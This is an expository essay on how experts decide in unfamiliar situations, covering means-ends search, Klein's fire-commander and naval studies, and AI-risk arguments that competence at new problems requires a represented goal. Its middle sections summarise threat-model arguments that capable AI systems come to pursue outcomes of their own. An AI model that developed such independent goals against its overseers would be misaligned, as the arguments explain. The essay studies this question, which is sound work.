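# How experts act in unfamiliar situations without explicit planning, and whether new problems require a represented goal

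## The question and the terms it needs

Research on expert decision making studies how people with long experience in a field decide what to do, often quickly and with incomplete information. Its most common subjects have been fire commanders, chess players and physicians. Experts often do well in unfamiliar situations, yet many report neither planning nor choosing. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed American fire officers about incidents that had tested them, and learned early on that the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing among alternatives. The interviews led to the recognition-primed decision model. The model's central claim, according to Gary Klein's web page *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that with experience, the first option a person considers can be a plausible one.

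These reports seem to conflict with two views. The first is an older picture of thinking as a search for means to an end, which Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, thought could describe human cognition in general. The second, from arguments about AI risk, is that competence at new problems requires a mind that stores a goal and searches for ways to reach it. How much the reports conflict with these views depends on what "search", "goal", "new" and "expert" mean.

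### Means-ends search

In means-ends search, a problem solver compares the present state with a goal, chooses an action that reduces the difference, and sets a subgoal when something blocks that action. The clearest case is a computer program, the General Problem Solver, because its makers had to write down every step. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described it in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959). They built it to match as closely as they could what college students said and wrote while solving logic problems aloud.

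The program works on any task that someone can describe in terms of objects and operators. An object is a state of affairs, such as a chess position or a logical formula. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. The programmer also supplies a list of the differences that two objects can show, ranked by importance, and a table linking each difference to the operators that affect it. The program then goes through a cycle:

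1. To turn object *a* into object *b*, compare them and pick out the most important difference. If there is none, stop.
2. To reduce that difference, look up an operator that affects it.
3. To apply the operator, check whether *a* meets its conditions. If so, apply it and return to step 1 with the new object. If not, set a subgoal of turning *a* into something that does meet them, and start on that subgoal at step 1.

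An everyday example is a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one. That is a difference of communication, and a telephone removes it. Someone who overheard only the phone call wouldn't know that it was about nursery school.

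Even small problems generate many of these subgoals. In one demonstration the program has to turn R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R, where the dot stands for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and ⊃ for "if … then". It can do this in three moves, by swapping the two sides of the "and", rewriting the conditional as an "or", and swapping the two sides of the "or". The program sets up sixteen goals on the way. It drops one immediately, after picking an operator that works only on an "or". To use that operator, it would first have to turn the conditional into an "or", which is no easier than the task it was already working on. Without such a check, the program could get stuck in a loop.

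People do the same thing aloud. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, gives a transcript of Cathy, a nine-year-old, working on a river puzzle. Three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds must cross in a boat that carries 200. Cathy sends the two lighter men over, turns to the heavy one, and gets stuck, remarking that someone has to sail the boat back. VanLehn codes this remark as a new subgoal, getting the boat back to the near bank. She solves the rest of the puzzle in the same way.

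### Search of other kinds

Means-ends search is a special case of a more general procedure that VanLehn also describes. The solver keeps a collection of the states reached so far. It chooses a state and an operator that applies to it, applies the operator, and tests whether the result is a solution. It then discards unpromising states and repeats. The solver need not consult the goal when choosing an operator. In what VanLehn calls forward chaining, the solver searches without ever setting a subgoal. It starts from the present situation, repeatedly takes an applicable action chosen by some rule of thumb, and tests after each step whether it has reached the solution.

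Look-ahead is working out what would follow from a possible action, one or more steps on, before taking it. A chess player who thinks "if I take that pawn, I lose the knight two moves later" is looking ahead, even if the player hasn't asked what separates the present position from checkmate. The early chess programs looked ahead by trying out moves and replies and scoring the resulting positions. The Computers and Automation paper notes that none of the programs then written for chess or checkers made essential use of subgoals. The General Problem Solver did use subgoals, but it looked ahead very little. Its designers conceded that means-ends analysis looks "only one step ahead", so they added a separate planning method that first solves a simplified version of the problem.

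Serial evaluation means examining options one at a time and taking the first that passes, without comparing them with each other. A driver who takes the first free parking space long enough for the car does this without setting subgoals or tracing consequences. The alternative is textbook decision analysis, in which a person lists the options and criteria in a table and picks the best option overall.

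Real decisions mix these processes. One commander interviewed by Klein and colleagues found an unconscious driver trapped in a crashed car. Standard procedure was to cut the car open with a hydraulic tool, and firefighters were shouting for it. The commander saw that the roof supports had snapped, thought of pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, and spent a few seconds imagining the lift, including the angle, how to support the driver's back, and how to turn the body. He went through it at least twice, found no problem, and gave the order. This is look-ahead on a single option. It is harder to tell whether he also used a means-ends step. He could have got the idea by asking what stood between the crew and the driver, but he had also once discussed lifting a victim out of a car and might simply have remembered it.

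So an agent that does no explicit means-ends search can still search in other ways. It can look several moves ahead without habitually setting subgoals, or try options one by one until one passes. The word "explicit" also needs care, because an expert who reports no search is reporting on conscious thought. Klein and colleagues regard introspection as an indirect measure with its own biases. When they asked an officer for alternatives to what he or she had done, the officer usually could think of none. They then asked what a novice might have been foolish enough to consider, and sometimes had to suggest the options themselves.

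### What makes a goal represented

A represented goal is an inner state that stands for an outcome. The agent tests its actions against this state, so changing only the state changes what the agent does. This definition is functional, so the agent need not be conscious of the state or able to put it into words.

A thermostat only partly meets the definition. It keeps a room near 20 degrees despite cold nights and open windows, and turning the dial changes what it does. But it only compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It doesn't test candidate actions, and if the boiler breaks down, it keeps signalling the boiler to turn on.

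A commuter might instead know the way to the office as a series of turns, left at the church and then right at the bank. This also gets the commuter to the right place every morning. The commuter learned the turns in order to reach the office, but doesn't use the destination to choose them while traveling. If the firm moves across town, the commuter will keep arriving at the old building until they learn new turns.

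A traveller with a map can find another way to the same place if a road is closed. The traveller can also switch to a new destination without any practice, and even the first turn may be different. The traveller therefore passes what might be called the goal-change test, in which we change what is worth achieving and see whether behaviour changes at once. Someone who has only memorised a string of turns fails this test.

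Means-ends search needs a represented goal because it compares the present state with the goal. But a goal can be represented without means-ends search. The traveller might run a finger along each road from the present position until one reaches the address. This is look-ahead, and it uses the address as a goal without setting any subgoals. Evidence that experts skip means-ends search therefore does not show whether they represent a goal.

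### Three grades of unfamiliarity

Newell, Shaw and Simon say that a problem exists when someone desires an outcome and does not immediately know how to attain it. That definition suits the design of a program, but it implies that a fire commander who sees at once what to do has no problem, however strange the fire. Recognition could then never solve a problem, because no situation it handled would count as one. We therefore have to judge how unfamiliar a situation is separately from how well the person copes with it. The obvious measure is what the person has met before, which gives three grades of unfamiliarity.

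The mildest grade of unfamiliarity is a new instance of a known kind. A fire commander called to a burning house has never seen that house, but has been through hundreds of house fires and knows the usual layouts and approaches. Similarly, a chess player may face a position from a game they have never seen, with the pieces in familiar formations. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the classic experiment of this type. William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players positions from real games, and masters reproduced them more accurately than novices.

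The next kind of unfamiliar situation is a new combination of known parts. Klein and colleagues describe the rescue of a semi-conscious woman who had jumped off a highway overpass and was hanging face down from the supports of a sign. The two standard rescue devices both attach from the front, so the commander rejected them. He then thought of the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to their ladders and which buckles on easily from behind. He knew the belt well and had done many rescues, but had never used it in one. A chess player faces a similar situation when an attack familiar from one opening arises in a pawn structure familiar from another.

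The most severe grade of unfamiliarity is a new kind of situation. One set of interviews concerned a fire at an oil pumping station, where a huge tank had ruptured and the oil had ignited. The small-town crews had never seen anything like it, and Klein and colleagues judged that the fire chiefs were, in effect, novices there. In chess, the example is a board with the pieces scattered in a way that no real game produces. Chase and Simon also tested recall of such boards, and the masters' advantage disappeared. Because the test measured memory, it shows that these boards are unfamiliar to masters but not how well masters would play from them.

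The grade of unfamiliarity depends on the person as much as on the event. The pumping-station crews eventually brought in consultants who had worked on fires of that size, and to the consultants this fire was of a familiar kind.

VanLehn draws similar distinctions based on the solver's mental processes. On routine problems, experts retrieve a schema, which is a stored description of a class of problems together with a procedure for solving them. On harder problems, they may have to combine schemas that each cover part of the problem, or they may reach an impasse, where the procedure calls for a step they cannot take. These distinctions match the three grades closely but not exactly. An expert can reach an impasse on a familiar kind of problem by picking the wrong schema, and might get through a new kind of situation without noticing anything wrong.

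### Who counts as an expert

Larrick and Feiler define expertise as knowledge of a particular domain, gained through experience or training, that leads to "superior, reproducible performance" on tasks in that domain. Performance must be reproducible because almost every outcome involves some luck, especially in small samples. The restriction to a domain also matters because skill in one field transfers very little to others.

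Reputation and fluent reasoning can be misleading substitutes for measured performance. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer, who can reason consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour and still predict nothing. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts agreed about who ranked high, but their rankings predicted performance poorly.

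Years of service are not a much safer sign of expertise. Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review* reports a study of almost 15,000 reviews that some 1,500 academics wrote for a medical journal over 14 years. By the editors' ratings, only 8 per cent of the reviewers improved, and those only slightly. An editor's rating is an opinion, so this is weaker evidence than a score against known answers. Still, the study doesn't support the assumption that people get better at a task simply by doing it for years.

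In the best-known study, Klein and colleagues chose 26 fire officers by rank and experience. The sixteen chiefs, four captains and six lieutenants had an average of 23 years in firefighting, and none had fewer than 12. The study examined how the officers made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct, and it found errors of judgment in some of the incidents. The officers were very probably experts, but the study did not measure their expertise. Chess players have ratings calculated from the results of their games, so there is much less doubt about which of them are good.

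### The points in dispute

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about how experts manage in new situations. They disagree about whether recognition works in truly unfamiliar situations, or only when the situation is basically one the expert already knows. They also disagree about how far experts look ahead before they act, and whether better experts look further. Finally, they disagree about whether experts represent the goal while they are acting, as the traveller with the map does, or only did so while they were learning.

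## The case that new problems require a represented goal

The argument that competence at new problems requires a goal comes mainly from researchers who worry about advanced AI. They ask what a machine would have to be like to do original science, but if they are right, their conclusion should apply to people too. Barnett and Gillen (2024) give one of the fullest versions in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, which they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of AI.

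Barnett and Gillen limit the argument to what they call hard tasks, such as curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. These tasks allow an enormous number of courses of action, very few of which succeed. They also keep producing new kinds of obstacles.

### Strategies defined by their outcome

We can define a task by its steps, as when we give a cook exact instructions for a cake, or by its outcome, as when we just ask for a cake and leave the cook to work out the steps. Nobody knows the steps for curing cancer, so we can only define that task by its outcome.

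Barnett and Gillen give the example of a designer who is building a fusion rocket and has to buy and test steel. If the steel fails the test, the designer might renegotiate with the producer or switch to another. If the team lacks a skill, it might learn the skill or find a route that doesn't need it. These responses have little in common, but each is right because it still leads to a working rocket.

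Barnett and Gillen conclude that the newer and more varied the obstacles, the harder it is to define a successful strategy by a sequence of steps, a rule of thumb or anything else except its goal. A system that reliably succeeds must therefore have some way to recognise actions that lead to success. It must also work out strategies on the spot, since it can't have memorised one for every obstacle.

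They give a formal definition of a goal that concerns only outcomes. Let *a* be the agent's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *g* whether the agent has achieved the goal. The goal is "consequentialist", in their term, if

MI(*a* ; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, and ε is a small number. Once we know how the world turned out, learning what the agent did gives us almost no further information about whether it succeeded. "Cure this patient" fits the definition, but "never lie to this patient" doesn't, because we can't tell from the patient's final state of health whether the doctor lied. Barnett and Gillen call rules like this constraints and expect real agents to have both constraints and goals.

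### The cost of preparing in advance

A system might instead prepare an answer to every obstacle before meeting any of them. Barnett and Gillen's first argument against this is that it takes more computation than waiting. Working out how to overcome an obstacle takes computation whether the system does it in training or in use, and a system that prepares for everything must do this for every obstacle that might come up, rather than only for those that do.

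Suppose that obstacles differ in 20 yes/no features, such as whether the supplier is late and whether the budget is fixed. That makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of obstacle. If each kind needs its own response, a system that prepares in advance has to work out over a million responses. If it then meets a thousand obstacles in its working life, more than 99.9 per cent of those responses go unused. A system that works out a response only when it meets an obstacle needs at most a thousand. With 30 features, there would be over a billion kinds of obstacle, but this system would still need at most a thousand responses.

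Long before Barnett and Gillen's paper, Ginsberg used this kind of count in *Universal Planning* (1989) to argue against a proposal to give a machine a table listing the right action for every situation it could sense. With *n* yes/no sensors, there are 2ⁿ situations. Ginsberg also showed that, in general, a circuit can't hold such a table in much less space than a plain list.

The simplest case is a machine that only decides whether to act. A table assigns a yes or a no to each of the 2ⁿ situations that *n* on-off sensors can distinguish, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables. By Ginsberg's count, an engineer with *g* logic gates can build at most 16ᵍ × (*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺¹ different circuits. If *g* is small, there are far fewer circuits than tables, so most tables have no circuit of that size. The two numbers become equal at about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors, and at about 20 million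 gates with 30 sensors.

Barnett and Gillen's other argument, about generalisation, would hold even with unlimited computation. If nobody can list the obstacles in advance, a system that relies on stored answers will have none for a new class of obstacle. A system that stores a target outcome can analyse the new obstacle and try to compute a way past it. This argument concerns the most severe grade of unfamiliarity, a new kind of situation, whereas the count of 1,048,576 concerns new combinations of known features.

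### Wasps, beavers and drivers

*The Road to Wanting* describes a gradual path from reflexes to planning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it for the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their account begins with a thermostat, which cannot predict what the heater will do or learn from the result.

The next example is the digger wasp. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times. But when he tried it on another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three rounds and took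 the cricket straight in. A retelling that became popular among computer scientists left out the second colony.

The wasp that changed her routine behaved as if she had learned that the routine would fail again. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that she might have been following another rule about when to skip steps. So her behaviour is compatible with a represented goal but doesn't prove that she had one.

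They guess that a beaver does more, although they say they are not beaver experts. A beaver may treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by any means that works, and adopt "add twigs here" as a subgoal. If the first twigs are rotten, it may expect similar-looking twigs to break too and fetch different ones.

Finally, they compare a driver who has memorised turns with one who has learned a street map. The two may do equally well on a familiar journey. But a town with 50 destinations has 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible journeys, and the first driver needs a separate list of turns for each. If any one of the town's 100 streets might be closed, that driver could need up to 245,000 lists, while the driver with the map only has to learn the 100 streets.

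Yudkowsky and Soares think even a little planning gives an animal an advantage. They argue that if planning were useless below the human level, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's. This is weak evidence, since a bigger brain might also improve an animal's eyesight or memory. The comparison of the drivers is stronger evidence because it shows where the savings come from.

### Deep and shallow problem-solving

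Yudkowsky had defended a related view in 2021, in a written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo suggested that AI could become much better than people at understanding the world and still be much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky thought the two were harder to separate than they look. He compared separating them to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A system trained to drive red cars well can also drive blue cars, because the skill is the same.

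Yudkowsky called skills of this general sort "deep". A shallow system has memorised many patterns, each of which works only in a narrow range of cases. The two men roughly agreed that one can recognise a shallow system by testing whether it fails on an example slightly different from those it learned from.

Ngo also suggested that it is fairly natural for a mind to follow rules about how to act. Yudkowsky replied that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A book of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" would have to contain all of that complication, he argued, while a hunter-gatherer needs only the simple goal and works out the rest by looking around. Ngo accepted that rules couldn't simply replace reasoning about outcomes, but he still doubted whether a mind's highest-level goals have to be about outcomes.

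Yudkowsky thought a shallow system might prove a famous unsolved conjecture if it had memorised enough patterns and could search deeply enough, even if it understood mathematics less deeply than people do. He was more doubtful that such a system could do research into making AI safe. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, later summarised Yudkowsky's view as "long lists of shallow heuristics" probably not scaling far enough to do this research better than humans.

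Yudkowsky objected to the summary because it also described him as calling the idea plausible. He thought a system that could do this research would be dangerous however it worked, because the research itself is so powerful. His claim is therefore less relevant to the question of represented goals, since it concerns what a system can do, not what is inside it. He and Ngo also had no measurements of how far shallow heuristics can scale.

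### Wanting an outcome and representing it

These arguments support two different conclusions, the first of which is about behaviour. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares argued that systems able to carry out long tasks will also want things "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome in this sense if it reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

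Soares borrows an example from Yudkowsky. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim about the inner workings of such a system. He also argues that it need not want the outcome it was trained to produce. For example, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people invented birth control.

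Whether a system wants something in the behaviourist sense depends on which obstacles we consider. Soares counts a chess program as wanting checkmate, because it wins whatever its opponent plays. One commenter replied that the program does nothing to stop someone who flips over the board. Both are right, because the program can overcome any legal move but no other kind of obstacle.

The second conclusion is that the system has a represented goal. A system can want an outcome in the behaviourist sense without having one.

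The conclusion about wanting needs very few premises. A system that reliably completes a task full of unexpected obstacles is reliably reaching an outcome despite obstacles. Soares admits that the point seems almost tautological. Barnett and Gillen reach the same conclusion by induction, and call such a system "behaviorally consequentialist". They argue that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles in pursuit of a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same class. The conclusion doesn't depend on how the system does this, so a system with a large enough store of memorised responses would qualify, and so would a fire commander who acts on the first option that comes to mind.

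The conclusion about represented goals needs three further premises:

- The obstacles must be too numerous or too new for stored answers to cover them. The count and the generalisation argument are both meant to show this.
- The system must choose actions by working out whether they lead to the outcome, which requires something inside it that stands for the outcome.
- That inner state must be separate enough from the rest of the system that changing it alone would redirect behaviour.

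Barnett and Gillen do little to establish the last premise. They define a goal as "a representation inside the AI", but they conclude that an observer could accurately describe a powerful AI as acting to achieve outcomes. Their formula has the same ambiguity, because they introduce *g* as an internal representation but also allow the mutual information to come from an outside observer's approximate model of the AI.

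Yudkowsky and Soares are more explicit about this gap in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. They define intelligence by the work it does, as a physicist might define an engine. Rocket engines and hamster muscles both produce motion, but they have very little in common inside. They also cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that, roughly, anything that pursues outcomes efficiently behaves as if it had beliefs and a utility function, which specifies how outcomes trade off against each other. But Yudkowsky and Soares warn that real AIs need not have separate parts for predicting the world and for steering it.

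An example from the 2021 discussion shows how an animal can want something without representing it. Yudkowsky suggested that when a cat fails to catch a mouse, the failure adjusts many small parts of its brain. Later, the cat looks up the adjusted patterns, with no obvious search at that moment. The patterns all point towards catching the mouse because past successes and failures shaped them.

Such a cat wants mice in the behaviourist sense. But if it had only these patterns, it would fail the goal-change test, because if mice suddenly became worthless to it, it would keep hunting them until new experience changed the patterns. Yudkowsky added that humans do more explicit searching than cats, and that this is partly why humans have spaceships.

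Soares wrote when AI was poor at long tasks, and he saw this as more or less the same fact as its lack of wants. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is hard to do that much programming without running into errors and returning to the task after each one. The agents therefore now show more persistence towards a goal in the behaviourist sense, at least within a single task, which fits Soares's prediction. This is weaker evidence that they have lasting goals of their own, because the user usually sets the goal in a written instruction and can replace it.

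### Systems that pursue whatever goal they are given

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection to Soares's essay. If a system is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?", that doesn't show that it wants X in the sense that matters for AI risk. It might do just as well with the same question about Y, in which case it would have a general skill at tracing actions to their consequences, without a goal of its own.

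One response draws on Soares's argument, in an earlier comment, that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to make a full plan in advance. For example, a biologist running a series of experiments would need an enormous decision tree to plan for every possible result, so the biologist has to keep reasoning as the results come in. But as someone pointed out in the same discussion, we could simply ask the system for the next action after each result.

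This would work, but a person or program has to keep asking about X. If a person does, the persistence comes from that person. If a program does, the program and the question-answering system together want X in the behaviourist sense, even if the system alone does not.

Christiano's objection therefore weakens the claim that competence brings lasting goals of its own, but not the claim that new problems require a represented goal. A taxi driver may have no personal interest in the passenger's address, and will have a different destination an hour later, but still has to keep the current address in mind to choose the turns. Similarly, a system that finds routes to X when we ask about X, and to Y when we ask about Y, passes the goal-change test easily. Yudkowsky and Soares also separate skill from goals, noting that two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled while trying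 to bring about very different outcomes.

### Rules that combine

Another objection is that the figure of 1,048,576 matters only if every combination of features needs its own response. If each of the 20 features is instead a separate fault with its own fix, 20 rules are enough for every combination, including the vast majority that the system has never encountered. If some pairs of faults need special treatment, that adds at most 190 rules, for a total of 210. If some triples do too, that adds at most another 1,140, for a total of 1,350. The case for computing a response on the spot therefore depends on how strongly the features interact.

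Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, made this objection to Ginsberg with a working program. Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways, which he thought was too many for a table. Chapman's program, Blockhead, handled 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. It acted correctly in all of them, using a visual system and a control circuit of 152 gates.

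Blockhead copies whichever stack is furthest to the right. It keeps track of a few places in the scene with movable markers, and works as follows:

1. Put a marker on any block, move it down to the table, and then move it right until it reaches the bottom of the last stack.
2. Read the letter on the marked block and find another block with the same letter.
3. Move anything on top of that second block onto the table, and then add the block to the new stack.
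4. Move the first marker up one block. If there is a block there, return to step 2. If not, stop.

The program doesn't need information about what the unwanted blocks are or how the rest of the scene is arranged, so it can treat a vast number of arrangements in the same way. Chapman argued that Ginsberg's proof applies to arbitrary tables, while real tasks have structure that a system can exploit. He noted that Ginsberg's reasoning would also make vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. However, Blockhead's visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation, so the 152 gates don't include the processing needed to see them.

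Blockhead has at most a partial represented goal. If we change the stack on the right, Blockhead immediately builds something different. But that stack is outside the program, and the program never predicts where an action will lead. To make it build the stack in reverse order, an engineer would have to change the circuit.

Ginsberg had also described a case that is harder to handle with combined rules. Someone tries to stack two blocks, but a baby keeps moving the first while the person fetches the second. The person might carry both blocks together, or lock the baby in the bathroom. Blockhead can only put blocks on top of other things, so no combination of its rules would lead it to lock a door. Chapman conceded that Pengi, a related program he had built with Philip Agre, could not recognize some kinds of new situation. He saw this as a limitation of Pengi, not of the approach, and thought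 that learning new skills through practice might help.

Stored responses and planning can also work together. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends storing reactions to whole classes of situations because, although this uses more memory, it saves time when the agent has to act. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that cover every situation from plans that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg had never objected to preparing for likely events. He argued that when something sufficiently unexpected happens, an agent must either plan again or remain limited by what its designers foresaw.

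## The case from fire commanders who act by recognition

The arguments for a represented goal rely on counting possible obstacles and on imagined cases such as the two drivers. The best-known opposing evidence comes from naturalistic decision making, the study of how people use experience to make decisions in the field. Its researchers interview and observe people such as firefighters, pilots and naval officers, who often have little time, poor information and a lot at stake.

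The US Army provided much of the early funding. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) reports that attempts to use traditional decision research for training and decision aids had been very disappointing. In 1985 the Army Research Institute began to fund a different kind of research, and in 1989 it sponsored a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, for more than 30 researchers. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), the book that came out of the workshop, lists four features of the decisions the researchers wanted to explain: the conditions keep changing, people must react as they change, the goals and tasks are ill-defined, and the people know their work well.

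In the book's opening chapter, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly argue that earlier research had concentrated on what they call the decision event, in which one person surveys a fixed set of options, weighs the likely consequences of each against stable goals, and picks one. Real work contains few clean examples of this. They describe a banker with agonising facial pain, which a sedative, two new fillings and a root canal fail to relieve. The hard part is working out what is wrong. A neurologist recognises a classic nerve disorder within five minutes and, from that diagnosis, prescribes a drug that ends the pain.

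### The interviews

The field's founding study began with Gary Klein's first interview with a fire chief, according to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* by ShadowBox Training, a training company that builds on Klein's work. The chief said the interview would be short because he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, he learned that nobody had written it down.

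Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco carried out the study in 1985, and the Army Research Institute published it in 1988. Seven of the ten fire departments they approached took part. The 26 officers they interviewed described 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Each incident had to be unusual or challenging to command. The researchers also rode along on some calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby.

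An interview usually lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then built a timeline and went back through it, asking at each decision what the officer knew, what other options the officer had considered, how long the choice took, and what someone with less experience might have done. Interviewers first pressed officers to explain their decisions in terms of rules, calculation or weighing options, and looked for other explanations only when an officer couldn't do so. If the questions biased the answers, they should have led officers to report comparing options too often.

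The researchers divided the incidents into 156 decision points, which they defined as moments when the officer could have taken a different course. An incident had five on average. They then coded how the officer had handled each one:

| How the officer reached the decision | Decision points |
|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a prototype | 124 |
| Matched it to one particular remembered case | 3 |
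| Consciously compared options | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 11 |
| Chose from options that someone else supplied | 0 |
| Applied a procedural rule | 0 |

A prototype is a remembered kind of situation, merged from many cases, that includes typical cues, goals, expectations and actions. Klein and colleagues also count the three particular cases as prototype matches, which brings the total to 127 of 156 decision points, or 81 per cent. Without the pumping-station fire, for which the local crews had no relevant experience, the share rises to 87 per cent. Comparisons account for under 12 per cent of all decision points.

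Both results surprised the researchers. Because the officers had so little time, the team had predicted that they would compare only two options. The researchers thought this hypothesis was radical, but it proved too conservative. They had also expected officers to reason by analogy with particular past fires, but an officer who has fought hundreds of house fires rarely thinks of a specific one. In one of the three exceptions, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and moved the crowd back.

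When officers did compare options, they did so briefly. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and could use either the remaining side rails or a hand ladder. He picked the ladder because it was safer. Another, worried about a gas leak, wondered whether to break into an empty house or look for a key, and decided that breaking in would look bad. The officers in these cases didn't look for further options or rate the ones they had on every relevant criterion.

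Officers estimated that they had made 78 per cent of the decisions in less than a minute, many of them in under 30 seconds. For a commander to compare four options on five criteria would take 20 ratings, plus five judgments of how much each criterion mattered. At five seconds each, these would take just over two minutes, and the officers had made nearly nine in ten of their decisions within that time. But their estimates leave out the time they spent working out what kind of fire they faced, which Klein and colleagues thought was often the most important part of the decision.

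### The recognition-primed decision model

In the original version of the recognition-primed decision model, a commander goes through the following steps:

1. Notice the cues, such as the colour of the smoke and the type of building, and what is causing what.
2. Match the situation to a prototype.
3. Take from the prototype a set of expectations about what should happen next, and a queue of possible actions with the most typical first.
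4. Evaluate the first action if there is time and reason to, often by mental simulation, which means imagining how the action would unfold in order to see whether it would work.
5. Carry out the action if it seems workable, modify it if it has a flaw that can be put right, or reject it and take the next in the queue.

A fire in an apartment building illustrates the first three steps. The commander found a laundry chute in flames and saw the fire spreading upwards from the basement. He recognised the kind of fire that climbs a vertical path through a building. Crews usually attack such fires from above, so he sent a hose to the second floor. He didn't consider evacuating the building, because he expected to contain the fire. Then he learned that it had passed the third floor and saw smoke coming from the eaves. He now recognised a different kind of situation, so he called for more crews and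 switched to searching for people.

A commander can discover that his first match was wrong when what he expects doesn't happen. At a plastics factory, a commander aimed hoses at what looked like the source of a simple fire. If the water had been reaching the source, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was further inside. He then went up to check a report that the roof felt spongy, because any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters. He found that the roof was spongy and ordered his crew off it.

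The roof example also shows why the coders found no procedural rules. The rule "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" only helps someone who can tell when a roof is about to collapse. The coders struggled to separate such rules from prototypes, since both link a recognised condition to an action. They counted a rule as procedural only if a complete novice could safely follow it, and they found none. The 127 matches could therefore include decisions that another researcher would attribute to a simple rule and a trained ability to recognise when it applies.

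The model also adds to Herbert Simon's 1955 proposal that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Klein and colleagues pointed out that Simon hadn't explained how people find a workable option without first generating many. Their answer is that experienced people think of a workable option first, a claim that Klein later tested on chess players. In an emergency, a commander who considers options one at a time always has an action ready, without having to finish a comparison first.

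Klein's team later added a step for diagnosing the situation. Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, a report for the US Air Force, sets out three variations of the model:

- **Simple match.** The decision maker recognises the situation, knows the usual response and carries it out. Klein thinks this is probably the most common case.
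- **Diagnosis.** The decision maker is unsure what is happening, perhaps because something has violated an expectation. One remedy is to check the features of the situation against known types. Another is to build a story that would explain the evidence.
- **Evaluation of an action.** The decision maker understands the situation, but runs the action through in imagination before committing to it.

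In a simple match, the action is a cached response, which the expert learned earlier and the situation triggers without any calculation of consequences at the time. Evaluating an action is different, because imagining what will happen is a form of look-ahead. Under the model, then, experts do sometimes think ahead, but they seldom need to do so for more than one option at a time.

Klein expects experienced people to decide by recognition when time is short, conditions keep changing and goals are ill-defined. He expects people to compare options when they are novices, have plenty of time, must justify the choice to others or need the best option rather than a workable one. One of his examples of comparing options is choosing a weapons system from competing bids.

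### Naval officers

Firefighting might be a special case, so a study from another field is useful. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, studied the officers who command air defence on the US Navy's Aegis cruisers. These officers have to work out, often from incomplete data, whether an approaching aircraft is a threat, and decide what to do about it.

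*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) breaks down 183 decisions from the 14 incidents, all of which were real. Of these decisions, 103 were about what was going on and 80 were about what to do. In 87 per cent of the 103 assessments, the officer identified the situation by matching its features to a known type. In nearly all the rest, the officer built a story. One officer, for example, explained an unidentified aircraft's erratic course by supposing it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. Stories were rare, but Klein reports that they were the key part of several incidents.

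The results for actions resemble those from the fires. Klein estimates that officers acted without any deliberate evaluation in 78 per cent of action decisions, used mental simulation in 18 per cent, and compared options in 4 per cent, or about three decisions. These percentages are based on Klein's count of 78 action decisions, whereas Hutchins and colleagues count 80.

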